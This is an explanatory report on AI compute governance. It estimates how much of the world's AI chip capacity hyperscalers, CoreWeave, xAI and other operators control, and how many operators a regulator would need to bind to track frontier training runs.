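# How Many Cloud Providers an AI Compute Regulator Must Bind: Hyperscalers, Neoclouds and Size Cutoffs

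## Who runs AI chips, and what a rule can ask of them

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors (AI chips, or accelerators), which are housed by the thousand in data centres. The capacity these chips supply is called "compute". Many companies that build AI models own few of the chips they use and rent the rest over a network, which has drawn governments' attention to the firms that rent them out. A government that wants to know who is training a very powerful model, or to stop a foreign company from renting the compute to train one, can require the firm that runs the chips to identify large customers, keep records of their use, report some of it, and refuse service.

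A compute operator is any firm that runs AI chips and decides who may use them, whether or not it owns the chips or the building that houses them. A rule might need to bind only five operators, since five very large American companies own most of the world's AI compute. It might need to bind about two hundred if it has to cover the smaller companies whose business is renting out AI chips, or thousands if it has to cover every business, university and laboratory with its own rack. Each additional firm raises the cost of enforcement, because the regulator must register it, inspect it and perhaps take it to court, but customers turned away by the firms the rule covers can go to any firm it leaves out.

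### The kinds of operator

Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre companies. Microsoft, for example, rents AI chips to outside customers, including OpenAI, and uses others for its own AI division and products. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of who holds the world's AI chips, the term usually covers Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. All five are American. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists nine, adding Apple and three Chinese companies, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

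Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Epoch AI thinks this probably made it a bigger owner of compute than Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025, though smaller than the hyperscalers. Other well-known neoclouds include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are at least dozens more.

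Regional and state-backed clouds serve one country or bloc, often with public money. For example, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) helps pay for supercomputers that national computing centres run. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, calls the government-supported part of its market "sovereign AI". This part made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of this hardware, so some of it is neocloud capacity with government support.

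A reseller sells access to capacity that another firm runs. Microsoft also does this when it rents some capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, which raises the question of which firm the law should treat as the operator. Marketplaces for spare chips work at a smaller scale. Vast.ai, for example, matches people and companies that have idle graphics chips with renters, and it need not own the hardware.

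Some organisations run AI chips only for their own use. According to Epoch AI, Meta has no cloud division; it uses its chips to select posts and advertisements and to train its own models. This group also includes ordinary companies that buy chips for control or privacy, and scientific centres such as the US national laboratories.

The labels overlap a good deal. Meta is a hyperscaler, runs chips for its own use, and also rents from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft is a hyperscaler and a reseller. A rule that names types of business will cover some firms twice and miss others. It seems safer to attach the duties to the activity of deciding who may use the chips.

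### Why regulators look to operators

Heim and colleagues argue for regulating AI through operators, which they call compute providers. Governments learn about the most capable AI models largely from what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to obscure that information. Chips are harder to hide because they are physical objects that an outsider can find, count and withhold. When the paper appeared, training a leading model took thousands to tens of thousands of chips in one place.

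The structure of the market also helps, because one operator typically serves several AI companies and already knows which of its customers are large. It can apply the checks to those few and leave the rest alone. Banks play a similar role in preventing money laundering when they verify customers and query suspicious transfers. If anything, compute should be easier to regulate, because far fewer operators have the capacity that matters than there are banks. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general models), own little of the compute they use. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's as Amazon and Google. These four hyperscalers and one neocloud provide most of the compute that the two developers use.

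Heim and colleagues give operators four roles, and each translates into a duty that a law could impose:

- A *securer* protects customers' models and data from theft. Many providers do this well enough to stop opportunists, provided the customer does its part, but almost certainly not well enough to stop a hacking group with a state behind it.
- A *record keeper* stores who its customers are and how much capacity each has used, so that investigators can trace a model back to its makers after something goes wrong.
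- A *verifier* actively checks things: whether the customer is who it claims to be, who ultimately owns it, whether the work on the chips fits what the customer declared.
- An *enforcer* limits or cuts off access. A law might bar operators from supplying a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have operators keep the records themselves and give them to the state only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. A regulator might still want routine reports of very large training runs.

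Some of these duties are harder for a small firm than others. Operators already keep most of the records for billing, and any of them can close an account. But checking whether a customer's work matches its description takes engineers and test data, which a hyperscaler has and a small neocloud may well lack. The number of firms a rule can sensibly bind therefore depends partly on which of the four roles it gives them.

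US export law was slow to address the companies that operate AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A commenter pointed out that Chinese users could send their work to rented machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. One obstacle was its own earlier guidance. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes BIS guidance that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

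BIS departed from that advice in a rule of November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foreign data centre that already has such chips needs authorisation before it starts to provide that access. Suppliers must also obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule therefore combines customer identification, record keeping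 and refusal of service, and it reaches operators partly through the firms that sell to them. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

### What an operator can see

How much a verifier can check depends on what the operator can observe. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of several more. The table summarises their findings.

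| Information | Do operators collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented, and for how many hours | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
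| The customer's code, data and settings | No, by design | Operators cannot normally inspect it |

Multiplying the number of chips on a customer's bill by the hours billed gives an upper limit on the computing that customer could have done, and very few customers ever rent enough to train a leading model. Usage patterns narrow down the candidates further, because a large training run keeps its chips almost constantly busy, with heavy traffic among them and little to or from the internet.

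It is unclear whether software can recognise such patterns reliably. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told AI workloads of ten different designs apart with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, but they are rightly cautious about it. In research of this kind, the researchers mostly generated the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. A 5% error rate could also be far too high when a classification leads to a report to the government.

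The last row of the table shows the main limit on what an operator can do. An operator can tell that a customer is probably training something very large, but not what the model is for, which data went into it or whether the developer ran a given safety test. It also cannot block one model while leaving the rest of the account running. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a sealed area in the hardware that might one day let a customer prove such facts without showing its code. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

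### When the operator is its own customer

All of this assumes that the developer, which might conceal something, is a separate company from the operator, which has no reason to help it. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Meta mostly does the same. Heim and colleagues warn that a company should not be able to escape the rules by booking such work as "internal provisions" or by failing to list itself as a customer, so they count large owners of compute as providers even if they never rent to anyone.

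That closes the gap formally, but a firm that keeps records on its own work is still reporting on itself, which is the problem that relying on operators was meant to solve. Heim and colleagues recognise this and have the same worry about close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, where both sides gain from fast progress and so have unusually strong reasons to collude on a false report. They propose more outside scrutiny, a scheme for whistleblowers and, in the longer run, rules on operators' independence, which the state might tie to an operating licence. This is a problem for a rule that stops at five firms, because the hyperscalers are the easiest operators to find and bind, but their records on frontier work are also the ones that most need an independent check.

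### The units: speed, H100-equivalents and TPP

A size cutoff needs a unit, and the usual units are based on a chip's peak speed. The standard reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 3,958 trillion at 8-bit. Precision is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that using fewer digits makes calculations faster but increases errors.

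Both of Nvidia's figures are for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of the university's machines, confirms that the speeds without this shortcut are half as high. The ordinary, or "dense", speeds are therefore about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 trillion is both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed.

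An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing power equal to that of one H100 chip. To convert other chips to this unit, Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

US export law uses *total processing performance* (TPP), which replaced an earlier measure in October 2023, as the law firm Baker McKenzie records. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 the two precisions agree:

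- 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The multiplication cancels out the speed a chip gains just by using shorter numbers. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule equals 758 H100s. This is consistent with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

The conversion is less exact for some newer chips. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits (3 × 4 against 1 × 8). A count in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difference because it is fixed at 8 bits.

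### Speed is not the total

All of these units measure how fast a chip or cluster can work, not how much work a customer has done with it. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, which equals peak speed times the length of the run times the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used total operations to set its reporting threshold for training runs, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

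Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That looks too high, because at the dense 16-bit speed those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some 38,000 would be enough. The 758 H100s of the 2026 rule, also at 34% of peak speed, would need more than twelve years. A cutoff on speed and a cutoff on total operations can therefore cover quite different customers.

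The difference also matters for evasion. A developer could start training a model with one operator and finish with another, staying below a limit on total operations at each. Heim and colleagues want operators to estimate speed as well as totals so that they can spot a customer renting enough chips to reach the limit at its current pace, even if it leaves early. This only works if the second operator also keeps records.

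## Counting the operators and their shares of compute

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, and chipmakers don't publish exact sales for most chips, so researchers have to estimate how much compute each operator controls from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei, starting in 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google is by far the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

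These figures run to December 2025 and were still the latest at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final when it did the analysis. That is a long gap for a market where the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in a year.

Lower figures are also in circulation. An earlier summary by Epoch AI had the five companies at about two-thirds of the total, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Most of the difference seems to come from a bookkeeping mistake, which Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, so it counted many of them twice. This added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. If the five own 71% of 20 million, they own 67.6% of 21 million, which is close to the old figure. A 5% error would likewise turn 63% into 60%.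 (The launch announcement carries the date 6 April but already has "over 70%", so Epoch AI may have edited it afterwards.)

The share rises in both editions, so the trend doesn't depend on the mistake. But the spreadsheet error moved the result by nearly half as much as two years of market change did. Other revisions have been larger for individual chip types. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, and in March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after switching to sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed. It seems wise to read 71% as "around 70%".

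### From revenue to owners

Epoch AI starts with the chip makers. It estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD sold from their reported revenue and estimates of average prices. It then divides the chips among owners. This is easy for chips that a hyperscaler designs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns all Huawei chips to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide because the company supplies most of the world's AI compute and has many customers.

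Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, but it doesn't name them and it changes the group it describes. Epoch AI collected these statements:

| Quarter ending | Group that Nvidia described | Share of its data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
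| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | A little over 50% |

Epoch AI takes the cloud providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The last row adds Meta, which has no cloud business.

Epoch AI splits the total between companies using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that, through January 2025, Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI averages the two sources and rounds. It then divides by 0.88, because data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and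 hyperscalers presumably don't buy its gaming products. This gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta about 11%, and Amazon and Google about 8% each.

Those shares describe 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. Epoch AI therefore checks them against the companies' capital spending, which they report without saying how much goes on chips. If Meta had still bought 11% of Nvidia's output in 2025, it would have spent a shrinking part of its capital budget on Nvidia's products even as it spent heavily on AI. Epoch AI thinks this unlikely and raises Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle's capital spending was around $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, about half of Meta's $72 billion. Oracle said that the "vast majority" went on computing equipment, since it leases its buildings, which gives it a share of 7–8%. The check works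 badly for Google and Amazon, which spend large sums on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

Hyperscalers' share of chips is larger than their share of revenue because large buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as they would at the average price. With *h* at one half and a discount of 5–10%, Epoch AI scales up hyperscalers' chip counts by a factor of 1.03 to 1.06.

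Finally, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range (a Monte Carlo simulation), and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. Epoch AI points out that part of the uncertainty is about the total number of Nvidia chips, which would raise or lower both companies' estimates together when two are compared, so overlapping ranges don't always mean that the smaller company might be the larger.

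The combined share of the five companies is more certain than any one company's share. If Epoch AI has credited Amazon with a few percentage points that belong to Google, the total stays the same, and Nvidia's own statements limit how far off that total can be. Oracle's share is the least certain, because the only evidence for its 2024 purchases is one Omdia estimate, and there is even less evidence for earlier years. This uncertainty matters little to a regulator that intends to bind all five.

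### CoreWeave, from megawatts to chips

CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute. It is publicly listed and does little except rent out AI chips, so its filings allow a much more direct estimate. CoreWeave disclosed how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) it had at the end of 2023 and 2024, but for 2025 it disclosed only the electrical capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 GPU count from that capacity.

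1. **Power per chip.** CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, which is 1,472 watts for each GPU. The chip itself draws about 700 watts, and the rest goes to other parts of the servers and the network. Nearly all the GPUs that Nvidia sold in 2024 were H100s or the closely related H200s, so Epoch AI treats the whole addition as H100s.
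2. **Chips from before 2024.** CoreWeave had 17,000 older GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes it retired about half of them in 2023. That leaves 65 megawatts of new capacity for 2023, or some 44,200 H100s at 1,472 watts each. The fleet at the end of 2024 comes to about 249,000 GPUs.
3. **Chips added in 2025.** CoreWeave's capacity grew by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the four quarters, to a total of 850. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought H100s, H200s and the newer B200s and B300s in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them outside China, with a delay of a few weeks to three months for installation. It allows 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300. This gives about 247,000 new GPUs, which are worth between 508,000 and 556,000 H100-equivalents because the newer chips are faster.
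4. **The working fleet.** Together these make about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents.
5. **Chips in storage.** CoreWeave probably also held GPUs that it had bought for data centres due to open in early 2026. Epoch AI includes these, which brings the total to 520,000 GPUs, or about 852,000 H100-equivalents.

The last step contains an error. Epoch AI writes that storage adds 79,000 GPUs, but its totals before and after differ by only about 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100-equivalents. Its power estimates also imply fewer than 79,000. Epoch AI expects CoreWeave to have opened 145–200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 and to have bought the chips for about 40% of that by the new year, which is about 26,000 to 36,000 GPUs at roughly 2,200 watts each. The 79,000 may be H100-equivalents mislabeled as GPUs, and the total of 852,000 looks sound.

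Two checks roughly support the estimate of CoreWeave's fleet. At typical rental prices, and with the chips rented out 80% of the time, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. The second check uses Epoch AI's study of a large site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle fills with chips for OpenAI. Each megawatt there powers 864 H100-equivalents, and at that ratio CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would power about 734,000.

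That second figure is below Epoch AI's range for the working fleet, 758,000 to 805,000. The range is probably too narrow, because the simulation varies the delays, Nvidia's sales and the power needs of the newer chips but not the assumption that CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as everyone else. Still, a 10% error would move CoreWeave's share of the world total by less than half a percentage point.

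### The owners nobody has listed

The five hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese buyers own some of the rest, leaving roughly a quarter with no listed owner. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of that share but thinks neoclouds may own most of it.

The remainder is smaller as a share of all AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting 71% for the hyperscalers, a little over 5% for China, 852,000 for CoreWeave and about 550,000 for xAI leaves about 3.4 million, or 17%. This part of the market would make a rule expensive to enforce, and three commercial sources describe its size and structure.

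SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has the longest list of providers. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 of them in November 2025, up from 169 that March and 124 in October 2024. They rated 84 and claimed "95% Coverage By Volume" in their subtitle, without specifying there what volume they meant. In the previous edition, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) claimed to cover 90% of "the GPU rental market by GPU volume", though their subtitle has "Rental GPU Value" instead. If the meaning hasn't changed, the 95% refers to the number of GPUs available for rent.

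That is quite different from 95% of the world's AI compute. Meta's own fleet is excluded because it isn't for rent. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips aren't GPUs, so they may be excluded too, even when other companies rent them. A count of GPUs also gives an old, slow chip the same weight as a new one. And the 84 rated providers include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which presumably hold much of the volume, so the figure doesn't show that binding neoclouds alone would capture a 95% share.

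The 209 is a loose count for a regulator's purposes. In a job advertisement in the same article, SemiAnalysis describes the firms it deals with as neoclouds, hyperscalers, marketplaces and sovereign projects. Some of the 84 rated providers hadn't yet launched a service or had nothing left to rent, and only 37 met the standard for a recommendation. Nanos and colleagues also looked up who owned the internet addresses of the machines they rented. In many tests of smaller providers, the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. These providers were reselling someone else's chips, so a count of names will include some chips twice. The 209 could also be too low, because the list has grown with every edition and SemiAnalysis was already retesting providers for the next one by June 2026.

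If SemiAnalysis's ratings cover 95% of rentable GPUs, as it claims, the 125 providers it tracked but didn't rate share about 5%, or 0.04% each on average. SemiAnalysis has an interest in a high coverage figure because it adds authority to the ratings, which bring readers to the reports and market models it sells. Patel and colleagues state that no client's payments depended on the ratings, which is some reassurance about the rankings but doesn't verify the 95% figure.

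The second source is CoreWeave, which has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. Epoch AI reports the claim without saying who made the estimate or what it measured. The claim warrants some caution because CoreWeave wants investors and customers to see it as dominant. Epoch AI's own quick check is consistent with the claim, however. It found that Lambda's and Nebius's revenues are small fractions of CoreWeave's, and it found no other neocloud close to CoreWeave in scale.

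If the claim is true of computing power, the next 15 neoclouds own less than 852,000 H100-equivalents between them, an average of under 57,000 each. Any smaller neocloud in the US and Europe must also own less than 57,000. That leaves more than 2.5 million of the 3.4 million unlisted H100-equivalents for other owners. Smaller American and European neoclouds could own all of these only if there were at least 45 such companies, each with nearly 57,000. More likely, many belong to other kinds of owner, such as clouds in Asia and companies that run chips only for themselves. Tesla said that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, about twice the average for those 15 neoclouds. A regulator could therefore bind every neocloud in the US and Europe and still miss a good part of the unlisted compute.

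Some of the remainder is also hard to regulate under American law. Nvidia says that its "sovereign AI" sales, 15% of data-centre revenue in 2025, went mainly to customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Epoch AI thinks these sales overlap little with the hyperscalers' purchases. If so, they could make up more than half of the unlisted quarter of Nvidia compute. The comparison is rough, because the 15% is a share of one year's revenue and the quarter is a share of all chips sold since 2022.

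The third source, Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), measures revenue. It puts neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the fourth quarter, up 223% from a year earlier. Synergy, a market-research firm, sells subscriptions to this data and advertises them in the same press release, which also forecasts sixteenfold growth. The total is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's claim. CoreWeave's $5.1 billion is only a fifth of $25 billion, and if the next 15 neoclouds together earned less than that, the remaining neoclouds must have earned about $15 billion.

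Part of the explanation may be that Synergy defines the category broadly. It includes "generative AI platforms" and data-centre space as well as chip rental, and it doesn't make clear whether the total includes revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it discusses as a related category. The $25 billion is good evidence that the sector is growing fast, but it can't be converted into a number of chips and would be a poor guide to how many firms a rule needs to bind.

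### What each additional firm adds

The table below combines these sources. The percentages are shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, whether or not the owner rents them out.

| Firms bound | Firms added at this step | Cumulative share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | About 25% | Epoch AI |
| 5 | Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% | Epoch AI |
| 6 | CoreWeave | About 75% | 852,000 of 20 million |
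| 7 | xAI | About 78% | 550,000 of 20 million |
| **Estimates for individual firms end here, apart from Tesla** | | | |
| 22 | The next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe | At most about 82% | CoreWeave's claim, if it refers to compute |
| Unknown | Chinese companies, through official purchases | About 5 points more | Epoch AI, for the group as a whole |
| Unknown | Everyone else | The remaining 12 points or more | No breakdown |

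The coverage gained from each additional firm falls steeply. The first five firms add an average of 14 percentage points each, the sixth about four, the seventh about three, and the next 15 less than a third of a point each. Beyond these 22 firms, nobody outside the industry seems to know how many owners there are, so a regulator that promised to cover 90% of the world's compute couldn't check whether it had.

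The ranking of the five largest owners is also less certain than their combined share. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 11–12% of the total. That leaves around 34–35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. A rule that bound only companies with a cloud business would exclude Meta, and the other four hold about 60%.

### Whether the hyperscalers' share is still rising

An increase from 63% to 71% in under two years suggests that a rule for five firms would cover more of the market each year. But Nvidia told investors that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026 and that its revenue had "diversified", though hyperscalers were still its largest group of customers.

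The percentages understate the change because the earlier one excludes Meta. In mid-2025 four cloud companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that including Meta would have raised the figure to about 60%. In the January quarter the five companies together accounted for a little over 50%, for which Epoch AI uses 53%. Their combined share fell by about seven percentage points within two quarters.

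Both can be true, because the 71% covers all the chips companies have bought since 2022, while Nvidia was describing a single quarter's sales. The 71% also includes TPUs and Trainium chips, all of which Epoch AI assigns to Google and Amazon. But the five own around 60% of Nvidia compute, so a run of quarters at 53% would lower that share. Their share of all compute might then fall too, unless Google and Amazon made up the difference with their own chips.

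Nvidia has an interest in emphasising a wider customer base. According to Epoch AI, it supports neoclouds, and invests in some, to prevent a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. That interest may have influenced its use of the word "diversified", but the percentages still fell. A fall in one quarter doesn't establish a trend, and large orders can easily move from one quarter to the next.

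Google's chips are also starting to go to other owners. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, to own rather than rent. Epoch AI calculates that the one gigawatt planned for delivery in 2026 would be roughly 600,000 TPUv7 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, far more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. If the chips arrive on schedule, a frontier developer could soon be the sixth-largest owner of AI compute, and a list of firms written into law in early 2026 would be out of date.

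### What a count of owners leaves out

Epoch AI tries to describe who controls compute, and it assigns ownership informally. It credits xAI with all of a data centre that outside investors partly own, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them. This suits a rule on operators fairly well, since the cloud company is usually the one that can refuse a customer.

Ownership figures show little about who uses the compute. Chinese companies reportedly rent American chips in data centres outside China, and none of that capacity is counted in China's 5%. Five leading frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of what OpenAI and Anthropic used is listed under other companies' names. A company's role can also change quickly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, according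 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It has gone from mainly using its own compute to supplying others, but the ownership table does not show this change.

The figures don't cover location either. Google's 25% includes chips in any country where Google has data centres, and a government may find it much easier to inspect the ones on its own soil. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a database of large AI computing clusters and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The 15% doesn't contradict Epoch AI's 5% for Chinese owners, because the database covers only large clusters that its compilers could identify, and it describes an earlier date. The paper also notes that many of the clusters are available over the internet, so their users may be in a different country.

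Smuggled chips are another gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and it counts them separately from China's official total. It assumes that none came from its listed hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they would reduce the unlisted remainder and leave the 71% unchanged.

The count includes some chips that are not yet running, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the maker records the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. Companies install chips at different speeds, so their shares of working compute could differ somewhat from their shares of chips sold.

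Epoch AI's data on chip owners omit the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of these chips, but Epoch AI considers both companies' programmes far smaller than Google's and Amazon's, so including them would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly. The data also omit chips from the Chinese maker Cambricon, which Epoch AI now tracks in its separate sales figures. Including those would raise China's share.

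## Deciding how much coverage the purpose needs

Binding seven firms would cover about 78% of the world's AI compute, and whether that is enough depends on what the regulator wants to see. A government that requires operators to report on their customers might want to track the largest frontier developers, learn of any very large training run, or know about every customer who rents around 750 H100s. Depending on the goal, it would need to bind anywhere from fewer than ten operators to several hundred.

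### Keeping track of the largest developers

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five large developers were using at the end of 2025. The table gives its central estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges, and the operators that supply each developer.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | Main operators at that date | Others with contracts, then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
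| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Google, Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google | SpaceX, through a contract with Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google | Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Lambda, Nscale, Volta |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX | Oracle, at least in 2024 |

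The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the roughly 20 million sold by then. That understates the developers' share, because their figures cover only working chips. The share is 38% if 16 million were working, or 51% if installation is slower and only 12 million were.

Some of these estimates are much better supported than others. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into 1.74 million chips, close to the 1.64 million it gets from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services. The Anthropic estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure in a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added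 most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. It estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at between 32% and 67%, and calls its estimate for Meta "vibe-sy". When the operator and the developer are the same company, outsiders have no cloud bill to look at, so a reporting duty would add the most information in these cases. They are also common, since about 3 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents belong to the developer's own parent company.

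At the end of 2025, a regulator could have noticed all five developers by binding only four operators: Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. Measuring how much compute each developer used would have required binding more operators. The five hyperscalers supplied between 78% and 91% of the developers' total compute. The 91% figure leaves out the 554,000 H100-equivalents in SpaceX's two large data centres, and the 78% figure also assumes that all of CoreWeave's running capacity went to these developers. Adding SpaceX and CoreWeave would have brought the share close to 100%.

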